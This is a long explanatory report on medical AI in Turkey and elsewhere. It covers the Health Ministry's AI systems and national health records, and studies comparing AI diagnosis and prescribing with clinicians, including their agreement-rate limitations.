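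The table lists the other main systems. The entry for REDES, an auditing tool, is based on Memişoğlu's budget speech of November 2025, in TBMM's *Plan ve Bütçe Komisyonu Tutanak Dergisi* (2025).

| System | Status when officials last described it | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METRA | In use, November 2026 | Screening mammograms | Marked suspicious areas | A doctor |
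| Neyim Var? ("What's wrong with me?") | In use, February 2025 | Symptoms that the patient enters | A suggested specialty | The patient, who books an appointment |
| REDES | In use, November 2025 | Procedures, payments and patient records | Unusual patterns | Health inspectors |
| RİTMİK | Partly in use, November 2026 | The patient's own health data | Explanations of the data | The patient |
| Brain bleed detection | Close to launch, February 2025 | CT scans of the head | Marked areas of bleeding | A radiologist |
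| RADİS | Pilot in one hospital, February 2025 | A doctor's request for a scan, and the patient's details | A score and a suggested alternative | The doctor who made the request |
| Chest CT reading | In development, February 2025 | CT scans of the chest | Suspicious masses | A radiologist |
| Brain death alerts | In development, February 2025 | MRI scans of patients in intensive care | An alert | A transplant coordinator |

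The ministry had also tested software that looks for decay on dental X-rays, but only in Eskişehir province. Sezer left it out of his slides because dentists had not finished checking its results. Other projects aimed to find heart problems in ECG recordings, identify high-risk pregnancies and predict which patients would miss their appointments.

Neyim Var? is the live system that comes closest to assessing a patient without a doctor. If Elif typed in her skin problem, it would probably suggest a dermatologist, and nobody would check that suggestion before she booked. A wrong suggestion would usually lead to a wasted appointment, but it could be more serious for someone who mistook a heart attack for indigestion. The first version ran on fixed rules, and the ministry later added machine learning.

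RADİS is unusual because it can recommend changing a decision that a doctor has already made. When a doctor requests a scan, it checks the patient's details and may suggest a different one. It also scores the options, for example giving nine points to the scan it recommends and five to the doctor's choice. Karakaş told the commission that, in research for the ministry, 48% of scan requests in Turkey were wrong and 10% were unnecessary. Turkey carries out about 50 million CT and MRI scans a year, so he estimated that 5 million of them are unnecessary. He expected RADİS to save 1.7 billion lira a year.

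The doctor can still order the lower-scoring scan. But if hospital managers saw the scores, doctors might follow the software even when they had good reasons not to. The software would then make many of the decisions in practice, without any change in the law. The same could happen with a program that suggested drugs.

Sezer also described a plan for a personal health coach inside e-Nabız. When the commission's chair mentioned that a chatbot had suggested paracetamol for a headache, Sezer replied that the coach could consider how much of the drug a person had already used. He gave a lifetime limit of 4 kilograms. Doctors normally apply a limit of about 4 grams a day for an adult, so the ministry's specialists would have to check such a rule before patients relied on it. Of the 11 projects, this one came nearest to telling patients what to take, although advice about a common painkiller isn't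 a prescription.

### Why e-Nabız matters for medical AI

e-Nabız collects a patient's examinations, test results, scans and prescriptions in one place, where the patient can see them and doctors can open them within the limits set by the privacy rules. It is part of a larger set of ministry databases. According to Memişoğlu's figures in Anadolu Ajansı, e-Nabız holds 13 billion digital examination records. The ministry's systems also contain 6.7 billion prescriptions, and doctors add an average of 2.1 million a day.

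The ministry's imaging archive holds 1.2 billion examinations and 632 million written reports. Developers can use these to train software on scans paired with radiologists' reports. Few countries have so much of this material under one authority. In the mammogram project, this allowed the ministry to add 193,000 images without negotiating with dozens of hospitals.

A national record could also help when software assesses a patient. A Turkish program with access to e-Nabız could check Elif's other medicines, past diagnoses and blood tests, even if she forgot to mention them. It might still miss that she hopes to become pregnant, because her record would contain that only if she had told a doctor. A prescription for folic acid might be a clue.

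The record would be just as useful afterwards. If Elif's cream caused a bad reaction and she went to another hospital, Nolla might never hear about it. The Turkish ministry could find the visit in its own data. Turkey could measure the results of AI-assisted treatment better than Utah can, if someone independent of the software's developers did the analysis.

Even a large record can contain errors, because doctors make mistakes, type in a hurry and sometimes enter a diagnosis just to order a test. Software that learns from their records may repeat those errors. If nearly half of all scan requests are wrong, as Karakaş reported, a program that learned to imitate them would be wrong about as often. The developers need specialists to label the right answers, which is slow and expensive.

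Privacy also limits how the ministry can use AI. Sezer said the ministry keeps health data on its own closed servers and can't send them to services on the open internet. The department was building a platform, YZ-VAM, for outside researchers. A researcher would write a program using realistic artificial records, the ministry would run it on real ones, and the researcher would receive only the results.

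The same rule has made large language models, the technology behind chatbots, difficult for the ministry to use. Sezer said it needs a model that works offline and understands how Turkish patients talk, for example when they complain of pain in their *böğür*, an everyday word for the side of the body. The Turkish medical vocabulary is probably the harder problem. Anyone with suitable computers can run versions of Llama and DeepSeek on a closed network, although Sezer named both among the tools that need an internet connection.

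### "Diagnosis with one click"

Memişoğlu spoke about one-click access to patients' records on 26 November 2026 at HIMSS Eurasia, a health technology conference in Antalya. He recalled patients who carried papers and X-rays from one doctor to the next and had to repeat their medical history each time.

The next morning, a newspaper reported the speech under the headline "AI revolution in healthcare: diagnosis with one click!" The article below it, *Sağlıkta yapay zekâ devrimi* (Kocabıyık, 2026), summarised the speech more accurately. In Anadolu Ajansı's longer account, the click opens the record and the doctor still has to make the diagnosis. As with the October headlines about Utah, someone who read only the headline would have believed that software had taken over a doctor's job.

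Opening a record quickly doesn't require AI, but AI could be useful for summarising it, since a doctor with a few minutes per patient can't read ten years of notes. However, a summary can leave out something important, and the doctor would have no reason to look for it. Memişoğlu spoke more generally of using AI to make the ministry's data "smart".

He also said that RİTMİK, an AI assistant, helps people understand their own health data. Haberler's *HIMSS Avrasya konferansı Antalya'da başladı, e-Nabız'ı Ritmik güçlendirecek* (2026) reports that RİTMİK will also let people describe their complaints, find out which specialty to see and get a notice when an appointment becomes available. Neyim Var? already suggests a specialty based on people's complaints, so the ministry may be planning to merge the two. The speech also covered Turkish-made AI ultrasound machines and capsule cameras for examining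 the gut, both still in development.

### Online certificates and electronic consent

Some of the ministry's digital services remove the need to visit a doctor, so they are easy to confuse with automated medicine. Memişoğlu said in Antalya that the ministry had renewed medical reports without a hospital visit for 995,000 people who were over 80 or fully dependent on care. He didn't attribute the renewals to AI, though they sound like a much larger version of Utah's renewal pilot.

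Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches digital health report system through online platform* explains a new regulation on such documents. Whether a doctor decides depends on the document:

- People who take part in unlicensed sports or social activities can get a health certificate directly through e-Nabız if they declare that they have no medical problems. No doctor assesses them, but neither does any software. The certificate rests on the person's own word.
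- For a job at a low-risk workplace with fewer than 50 employees, a doctor still prepares the health report. The regulation lets any doctor in the public sector do it, to reduce crowding.
- Patients can renew disability reports, and reports for medicines and medical equipment, through remote care that home healthcare units coordinate. The patient stays at home, but the article describes a healthcare service and doesn't mention automated approval.

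The regulation also ends written applications, so every request for a report now goes through an electronic system. Software that receives an application does clerical work, and its role would become medical only if it also decided whether the applicant was healthy.

On 17 October 2026, Memişoğlu told a symposium for doctors and judges that a regulation on rights and communication in healthcare was almost ready. A Haber reports that under the regulation, patients will give informed consent electronically and track their complaints on a digital platform. Electronic consent could help if software ever played a larger part in treatment, because the form could record that the patient knew about it. However, patients often click through forms without reading them, while a doctor who explains a risk aloud can at least see whether the patient looks confused.

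### How busy are Turkish doctors?

TBMM's minutes of the 2025 budget debate give 1.048 billion visits to health services in Turkey in 2024, and 930 million in the first ten months of 2025. With a population of about 86 million, the minister's total for 2024 works out to roughly 12 visits per person. That total includes visits to services of every kind, so the number of consultations with a doctor must be lower.

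Memişoğlu told parliament in November 2026 that Turkey had 251,000 physicians, including 118,000 specialists, and that the health system served more than 3 million people a day. A year earlier he had listed about 62,000 general practitioners and 112,000 specialists. The number of doctors can't have grown by almost half in a year, so the newer total probably includes groups that the earlier list left out, such as doctors in specialist training.

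The pressure is clearest among family doctors. Turkey has 31,111 of them, and their health centres received 343 million visits in the first nine months of 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Sağlık Bakanlığının 2027 yılı bütçesi TBMM Plan ve Bütçe Komisyonunda*. That is about 11,000 visits per doctor, or 60 per working day. If every visitor saw the doctor, and the doctor did nothing else for eight hours, each visitor would get eight minutes. The true average could be higher, because some people come only for an injection from a nurse, or lower, because doctors also have paperwork and home visits. Eight minutes is enough to prescribe an acne cream, but it is tight for a patient with diabetes, high blood pressure and a new pain.

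An AI service could take over some simple visits and leave more time for difficult ones, much as Nolla's medical adviser argues in Utah. The other argument from Utah, that patients wait too long to see anyone, is weaker in Turkey if the ministry's figures are right. Anka Haber reported Memişoğlu as saying that unmet requests in the state's appointment system had fallen from 4 million to 390,000. In 2025 he had said patients could get a same-day appointment in 72 of 79 specialties. These figures don't count people who gave up looking, and a same-day appointment somewhere in the province may not be one a patient can reach.

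So far the ministry has mostly relieved the pressure by giving more work to family doctors. They can now prescribe nearly 2,000 drugs, including ones for blood pressure and cholesterol. Memişoğlu credited this with moving 77 million examinations out of hospitals. The ministry is also about to finish hiring another 38,000 health workers.

Turkish doctors issue 2.1 million prescriptions a day. That volume makes automation tempting, but it is also a reason for caution. If software wrote 1% of those prescriptions, it would write 21,000 a day. At the 95% agreement rate that Nolla must reach in Utah, physicians would object to about 1,000 of them.

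### Who wants AI to make clinical decisions?

The ministry says publicly that AI supports doctors, and Memişoğlu has described METRA the same way. In Seoul in October, he argued that fair access to technology matters as much as its speed, according to Anadolu Ajansı. The two officials who spoke to parliament's commission went further than the minister has.

Karakaş said Turkey is at the third level of a scale of automation, where a radiologist and the software both read a scan and the software shows the radiologist what it has found. At the fourth and fifth levels, the software would work alone. As an example, he said that software from Gleamer, a French company, reports some X-rays without a doctor's approval. He argued that there was no other way to cope with the number of X-rays taken in emergency departments at night, and he was certain that people would eventually stop reading routine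 chest X-rays.

He also told the members of parliament that full automation would need a new law. If a licensed product causes a patient to die or lose an organ, he asked, is the doctor responsible, the hospital that installed it, or the ministry that approved it? Sezer, a doctor himself, called legislation the hardest part of the chest CT project. He said the open questions included whether AI can decide as a doctor does and what happens when it is wrong, and he asked the commission for help. Officials at the ministry and its institute have therefore considered letting software act alone, at least for reading images, but neither official mentioned prescribing.

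Karakaş may be right that X-rays will come first. A radiologist's report on a possible fracture usually goes to another doctor, who examines the patient before acting on it, while a prescription passes only through a pharmacist before reaching the patient.

Members of parliament at the meeting mostly asked questions. Zülküf Uçar, from the opposition DEM Party, asked whether AI errors had led to a malpractice case in Turkey and whether the French system had produced harmful reports. He didn't argue for or against letting software decide. Halit Yerebakan, a heart surgeon and member of the governing AK Party, called full automation in every area of life utopian and favoured tools that speed up doctors' work or direct patients to a doctor. He said language models were wrong about 20% of the time, which could be fatal in medicine, though his estimate was for the general models of early 2025 and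 newer ones may do better.

Opposition politicians have since concentrated on other problems in healthcare. In November 2026 the doctors among the YENİ Party's members of parliament criticized the ministry's 2027 budget, which one of them, Aylin Yaman, called unacceptable. Haberler's *YENİ Partili hekim milletvekilleri 2027 sağlık bütçesini yetersiz buldu* (2026) lists preventive care, the large "city hospitals" and violence against health workers among their complaints, and its summary doesn't mention AI.

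It is unclear whether the Turkish Medical Association, the country's main professional body for doctors, has taken a position on autonomous prescribing. Specialists such as Özgür Mehtap and Fatih Karaaslan have been cautious about medical AI in general, but neither was discussing a pilot like Utah's.

Turkish researchers also disagree with one another, and most of those who addressed the commission build or fund medical AI. Yerebakan works with a group that has developed two language models for heart disease. He complained that Turkish scientists can't get enough computing power to train such models, and he wanted TÜSEB to provide it. Karakaş reported that people trust AI less when their health or money is at stake, citing studies from the Netherlands and the United States and a survey his institute was running in Turkey. If that survey covers whether patients would accept a prescription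 from software, its results would be worth publishing before parliament debates the question.

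## How well does AI diagnose and choose treatment without a doctor?

In tests, the best AI systems now take a medical history and suggest likely diagnoses roughly as well as primary care doctors, and they do much better on some difficult written cases. There is less evidence on how well they choose a drug and dose, and even less on how well they judge skin from photographs, which Nolla's acne app has to do. None of the studies below tested whether real patients treated by software alone recovered as well as patients treated by a doctor.

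Many of the published scores are also agreement rates, like those in Utah's pilots, so they don't show who was right.

### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care cases

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic's software with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care visits and found that their treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time.

The study used consecutive visits from the first week of March 2025, mostly for everyday problems such as sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. The researchers left out duplicates, incomplete transcripts and visits that lacked notes from both the software and the clinician. Each patient first described the problem to the software in a text chat, and the software wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. The clinicians were physicians or "advanced practice providers",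 a group that includes nurse practitioners.

The clinicians didn't work independently of the software, because they received its note before the visit. In the published examples, their own notes contain many entries such as "See intake", and in one the clinician approves the "plan of care from intake". Some of the agreement probably comes from clinicians accepting what they had just read, as the researchers acknowledge.

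The researchers used another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4, for most of the judging. They gave it pairs of notes and written rules for deciding whether the notes in each pair matched. Based on GPT-4's comparisons, the software and the clinician had the same leading diagnosis in 405 of the 500 cases (81%). In 477 cases (95.4%), at least one of the software's four most likely diagnoses matched the clinician's.

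A physician then reviewed 97 cases in which the leading diagnoses differed. (With 405 matches there should have been only 95, and the paper doesn't explain the other two.) The physician preferred the software's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9, and couldn't decide in 17. In the remaining 36, the two diagnoses were the same but worded differently. Counting those 36 as matches raises the agreement rate to about 88%. However, the physician could easily tell which notes came from the software, and all the study's authors owned equity in Doctronic.

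Nobody followed up the patients, so the study can't settle who was right. The researchers write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy".

### Why the treatment plans matched more often than the diagnoses

The 99.2% figure comes from the AI judge rating the treatment plans consistent in 496 of the 500 cases. The judge's rules for consistency were very loose. Two plans matched if they took a similar general approach, even if the drugs and doses differed, and the rules give ibuprofen and naproxen as an example of a match. Plans also matched if one contained everything in the other plus more, or if both had the same treatment but only one included a test first.

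Under these rules, at least 91 of the 95 cases with different leading diagnoses still counted as a match on treatment. Sometimes this is sensible, since a cold and a viral throat infection both call for rest and painkillers. But the software also wrote long plans with several options, which are easier to match than short plans.

One published case shows the problem. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, and the software's leading diagnosis was a viral infection. Its plan listed acetaminophen, a test for strep (a bacterial infection), and amoxicillin if the test came back positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it straight away, yet the judge counted the two plans as consistent.

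Software that prescribes alone would have to decide whether this woman gets amoxicillin today, because a pharmacy can't act on a list of options. The study didn't test that kind of decision. The judge also made mistakes in the other direction, as in a case of acid reflux where it called the plans inconsistent although both notes recommended an endoscopy and omeprazole.

Doctronic tells patients on its web page *Moles vs. Birthmarks* that 99.2% alignment means its recommendations match what human doctors "would prescribe" in the vast majority of cases. The study doesn't support that, because two plans could match even if they contained different prescriptions.

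A study with a stricter rule for what counts as a match produced a very different number. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* summarises the study, which covered 461 urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Software from K Health made recommendations before a physician saw the patient, and these matched the physician's in 56.8% of cases. According to ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, a match required the same diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals.

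| Software | What had to match | Cases that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | The general approach to treatment | 99.2% |
| Doctronic | Any of the four likeliest diagnoses | 95.4% |
| Doctronic | The leading diagnosis | 81% |
| K Health | Diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals | 56.8% |

Hayat and colleagues report that expert reviewers rated the recommendations of K Health's software optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%, so the low score doesn't mean that the software was bad. The clinicians did better when a patient's account changed during the visit.

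### Taking a history and reaching a diagnosis

The most informative study with real patients tested AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google is developing. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked the questions and suggested diagnoses by itself, but a physician watched every chat live and could stop it. The patients then saw their usual clinic staff, who made all the decisions.

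Eight weeks later, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's first choice was right for 56% of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. The right diagnosis was among its first three for 75% of them and among its first seven for 90%. A list of seven is useful to a doctor who is about to examine the patient, but software that prescribes has to act on one diagnosis, so the 56% is more relevant. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 66%.

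AMIE had only a conversation to go on when it produced that seemingly poor result. In 46 of the cases, the final diagnosis depended on a test such as a scan or a blood sample. The clinicians' first choices can't easily be scored the same way, because many of the final diagnoses were the clinician's own judgement. Brodeur and colleagues instead asked reviewers to compare the two lists of diagnoses without knowing who had written which, and the reviewers found no significant difference in quality. AMIE did well to achieve this without examining anyone, though it may also have helped the clinicians, who could read its transcript before the appointment.

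The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. By the rule of thumb used for Nolla's first 100 patients, this rules out only problem rates above about 3%. Brodeur and colleagues record that a supervisor added or corrected something three times, including once when AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six such occasions.

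The study excluded emergencies, mental health complaints, patients with a known pregnancy and people whose main language wasn't English. Even so, two people turned out during the chat to want help with a different problem from the one they had booked for, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The makers of an acne app should expect such patients too, and a questionnaire about skin gives them little chance to explain what they need.

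Physicians did better than software working alone in a more recent test. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) covers 120 telehealth consultations, 30 in each of four groups. Physicians scored 84% for the quality of their diagnoses, and a system called AI co-clinician scored 73%. Physicians scored 90% for their management plans, and the system scored 82%. The groups were small, so these gaps could be partly due to chance. The software was furthest behind on empathy, on checking what patients understood, and on asking about past illnesses. Asking about past illnesses matters more for prescribing than empathy does, because they often determine which drugs are safe.

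AI has its most impressive results on written cases. In October 2026 Microsoft reported that its MAI-DxO system diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors who were allowed to look things up diagnosed about 36%. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that one AI model plays the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, another picks tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the costs, and a fifth checks the work.

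In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 by itself used its tests to look for nerve problems. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

The doctors' 36% is less poor than it looks. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that they were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. Someone had also recorded the important facts of each case beforehand, such as how little fruit a patient ate. With a real patient, the software would have to determine what to ask. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at an American medical centre.

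Prescribing software also has to recognise people it shouldn't treat, and chatbots have been unreliable at this. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. The study used written scenarios, and few acne patients are in danger. But if Nolla's safety depends on passing difficult cases to a clinician, its accuracy in doing so matters as much as its choice of cream.

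### Judging skin from photographs

The studies of AMIE and Doctronic used text chats, so they don't show how well software reads a photograph of skin. Acne was also the software's main diagnosis in at most one of Doctronic's 500 cases, since it isn't on Hayat and colleagues' list of every main diagnosis the software made more than once.

An acne app must distinguish acne from other conditions and grade its severity. Dermatologists grade severity by counting spots or by judging the overall appearance, often on a scale from clear to severe. Software should be good at counting, but two dermatologists looking at the same face may choose neighbouring grades, so there is no perfect answer to score the software against.

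Confusing mild acne with moderate acne often does little harm, since both may be treated with the same cream. Missing severe acne is worse, because severe acne can cause deep, painful lumps that leave permanent scars, and it usually needs pills that Nolla's software can't prescribe. These lumps are sometimes easier for a doctor to feel than to see on camera. An overall accuracy score would therefore be less useful than the share of severe cases that the software correctly turned away.

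Several conditions look like acne:

- **Rosacea** causes redness and spots, mainly in the middle of the face.
- **Folliculitis** is inflammation of the hair follicles. If yeast is the cause, the spots tend to be itchy and similar in size, and antibiotics can make them worse.
- **Perioral dermatitis** is a bumpy rash around the mouth. Steroid creams often trigger it, so one question about creams may be more useful than five photographs.
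- **Ingrown hairs** after shaving cause bumps on the beard area, especially in men with curly hair.

Blackheads and whiteheads are the best visual clue, because they are typical of acne but not of the other four conditions. But they are small, and a blurry photo or make-up can hide them. Searching for evidence against the leading diagnosis, as MAI-DxO does, would be useful here, because someone who opens an acne app has already suggested that they have acne.

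Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where inflamed spots can look purple or brown. Developers have often trained skin software mainly on photographs of lighter skin, so it has tended to do worse on darker skin. Mistakes can also do these patients more harm, because inflammation often leaves dark marks that last for months. Both untreated acne and an irritating cream can cause that inflammation.

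A single agreement rate can hide this problem. Suppose 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients have dark skin. If physicians endorsed the software's choice for 88 of the other 90 patients but only 7 of these 10, the total would be 95, and Nolla would meet its target despite a 30% disagreement rate for patients with dark skin. Utah's population is mostly white, so the first 100 patients may include fewer than 10 people with dark skin. The state would need separate results by skin tone, probably from many more patients, to notice the difference. Nolla's medical adviser gave KSL no breakdown by skin tone for the company's earlier test on 10,000 cases.

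### Choosing a safe drug and dose

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026) compared a version of AMIE, working alone, with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios that ran over several visits, with actors as patients. According to Google, specialists judged that AMIE matched the physicians in overall reasoning and gave more precise plans that followed guidelines more closely. The researchers also wrote a multiple-choice test from national drug guides, though knowing facts about drugs is probably the easy part for software.

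In the Boston study, AMIE also wrote management plans, which neither the patients nor their clinicians saw. Reviewers found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but they rated AMIE's as less practical and less cost-effective.

Software seems to do much worse when the test requires the right treatment instead of a reasonable one. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a system called AI Doctor got the diagnosis right in 91% of 254 invented cases but the treatment right in only 54%. GPT-5 with basic instructions scored 87% and 38%. GPT-5 also tended to answer at once, averaging less than one exchange per patient, while AI Doctor averaged about 12. Doctronic scored far higher on treatment than on diagnosis, probably mainly because the scoring rules were different. An AI vendor produced the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about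 its exact percentages.

Researchers have also studied treatment less rigorously than diagnosis. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with several newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 150 cases. Its main question was whether the Doctorina system named the right condition more often than the physicians did, and the treatment scores were only exploratory.

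#### Interactions

A language model doesn't necessarily check for dangerous drug combinations, even when it has a full list of the patient's medicines. With such a list the check should be simple, and pharmacies have used ordinary databases for it for decades.

In one of Doctronic's published examples, a 66-year-old woman had a sore throat. The software correctly gave thrush, a yeast infection, as the suspected diagnosis and listed her regular medicines, including valsartan and hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure. It then suggested ibuprofen for the pain. Taking those three drugs together can injure the kidneys, particularly in older people, so doctors generally try to avoid the combination. The clinician's plan didn't include ibuprofen.

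The AI judge counted the two plans as consistent and the diagnoses matched, so the case didn't qualify for the physician's review. Hayat and colleagues report that the software never introduced a potentially harmful error when the diagnoses differed, but a bad interaction could just as easily occur when the diagnosis is right. A few days of ibuprofen would probably have done this woman no harm. But a simple database check would have caught the mistake, and any company that lets software prescribe should run one on every prescription.

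Drug interactions are less of a concern for Nolla's software, because drugs applied to the skin rarely interact with other medicines. The risk would grow if the company added tablets. For example, doctors sometimes give women spironolactone for acne, and taking it with lisinopril, the blood pressure drug that Dale takes, can raise potassium to a dangerous level.

#### What patients leave out

The same woman told the software that her medicines hadn't changed recently. The clinician found out that she had taken metronidazole, an antibiotic, the week before. Antibiotics can lead to thrush, so this helped explain her symptoms. The discovery didn't change her treatment, but a patient who forgot to mention a blood thinner might be harmed.

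People also forget to mention things to doctors, but a good doctor asks again in different words. Developers can design software to do the same, but when it answers without asking for more information, the results can be bad. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues deliberately gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions, much like those people type at home. Only 31% of its 94 answers were correct. Newer models would very likely do better, but they still can't use facts the patient leaves out.

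#### Pregnancy

The studies of real patients provide little evidence that applies to Elif. The hospital's ethics rules required Brodeur and colleagues to exclude patients known to be pregnant. In another of Doctronic's examples, a 42-year-old woman had pain in her side. The software proposed a CT scan of her abdomen and pelvis, and ciprofloxacin if she had a kidney infection. Doctors normally ask a woman of that age about pregnancy before ordering either. Neither the software nor the clinician noted an answer, although the question may have come up in conversation. The reviewing physician rated the software's note better than the clinician's.

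A fixed question probably protects patients better here than a capable model does, because the app can require every patient to answer it before continuing. Utah's rule that Nolla must block pregnant patients or pass them to a clinician works this way. The company could cover Elif's case by also asking whether the patient is planning a pregnancy.

### Software that advises a clinician

Two large studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested decision support, so their results apply only indirectly to autonomous prescribing. The clinics' software, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. It ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

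*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinicians, about half of whom had AI decision-support software. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

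Even when AI Consult's final signal on the treatment was green, the reviewing physicians found a treatment error in about 34% of visits. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the true figure could be rather different, but the clinics couldn't have relied on a green signal alone to approve prescriptions.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The model was again GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the software and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the software cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction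 to an 8% increase. Clinicians with the software wrote better notes but didn't prescribe antibiotics correctly any more often.

Experts also checked 1,000 of the software's red alerts and found the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of them. The clinicians ignored plenty of good advice, although the usual argument for involving them is that they can ignore bad advice. They followed the alerts fully in only about a fifth of cases, and the experts thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

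An American trial from 2024 supports the same conclusion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. This is a serious argument for letting software work independently, since adding a doctor may remove much of its advantage. However, the cases already included the relevant facts, and software still seems weakest at collecting them.

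### Evidence in Turkish

None of the real-patient studies described here took place in Turkey or in Turkish. Brodeur and colleagues accepted only patients whose main language was English, and Hayat and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to speakers of other languages.

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action in Japanese scenarios with clear warning signs. The Japanese language may not have been the cause, because ChatGPT Health made the same kind of mistake in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

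Current models write good Turkish, but patients' everyday words for symptoms, which worried the Health Ministry, could still lead to a wrong diagnosis. For example, a patient who types *sivilce* (pimple) into an acne app could have acne, folliculitis or rosacea. Turkish dermatologists could test this fairly cheaply by letting patients describe their skin to the software in their own words before an ordinary appointment, then comparing the software's diagnosis with the dermatologist's.

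### Compared with the care people actually get

Doctors and other clinicians make many mistakes too. The figures in Korom and colleagues imply that the reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits handled without the software, and a treatment error in about 57%. In the later trial, clinicians working without AI made the right decision about antibiotics for only 46% of feverish patients. These were busy clinics in Nairobi, and dermatologists in Istanbul would presumably do much better with acne. But American physicians at Cedars-Sinai also made less than optimal decisions in about a third of cases.

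Online doctors may be a fairer comparison than an in-person dermatologist, since many of Nolla's customers would otherwise use a similar service. However, a study in which 67 volunteers tried eight virtual-visit companies suggested that online doctors may be worse than in-person doctors at handling ankle injuries and suspected strep (reported in Fortune, 2016).

An error rate is also very different from a rate of harm. The physicians reviewing Penda's records faulted more than half of the treatments, yet in the later trial at the same clinics, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Many illnesses get better whatever the clinician does. The software's mistakes are therefore less alarming than they first appear, but a pilot's report that nobody came to harm is also less impressive.

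Waiting for treatment also harms patients. Suppose the software gives an unsuitable cream to 5 patients in 100, and a dermatologist does so to 3. For patients who could see the dermatologist this week, using the software means two more bad prescriptions per 100. Among patients who would have waited six months, 95 in 100 get a suitable cream half a year sooner, and some of them avoid scars. The stakes are greater with high blood pressure, because both months without treatment and a long series of careless renewals raise the risk of a stroke.

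Patients need good care as well as quick access to it. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system.

A trial that gave some patients the software and others ordinary care, delays included, would measure both effects together. Companies can clearly recruit enough people. Google offered 5,960 American adults a three-way comparison of chatbots through its health app, according to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), although those chatbots only helped people prepare for an appointment. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. No results from it had come to light by 6 December 2026.

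## What do other countries and US states allow?

Few governments have gone as far as Utah. China has banned AI-generated prescriptions since 2022. At a Saudi clinic, software planned the treatment, but a doctor had to sign each plan. Each EU country decides who may prescribe. California will soon stop clinics from letting AI do licensed work by itself. Software may help assess patients in all these places, so the main difference is how much of the prescription it may prepare before a doctor takes over.

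### China

The ban comes from national rules on online medicine. The National Health Commission and the State Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued them on 8 February 2022, with immediate effect, according to Mok's *Implementing Rules for Overseeing Online Diagnosis and Treatment* (2022). The doctor who sees the patient must issue the prescription personally, according to TechLife's *It Is Strictly Forbidden To Use Artificial Intelligence To Automatically Generate Prescriptions*. The rules are officially a trial, but Chambers' legal guide *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) still treats them as current.

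China allows doctors to use AI for advice. According to Chambers, software that directly influences treatment is typically a Class III medical device, China's highest risk class, and its developers generally have to supply clinical evidence. An app that suggested acne creams could therefore face a stricter device review in China than in Turkey, where it would probably be in Class IIa.

A Turkish clinic could let software draft Elif's prescription for a doctor to sign. In China, even the draft would be risky, because the ban covers generating a prescription, and a doctor who only clicked "approve" probably wouldn't have issued it personally. Elif would also have to see a doctor in person about new acne, because since 2018 China has allowed online treatment only for follow-up care.

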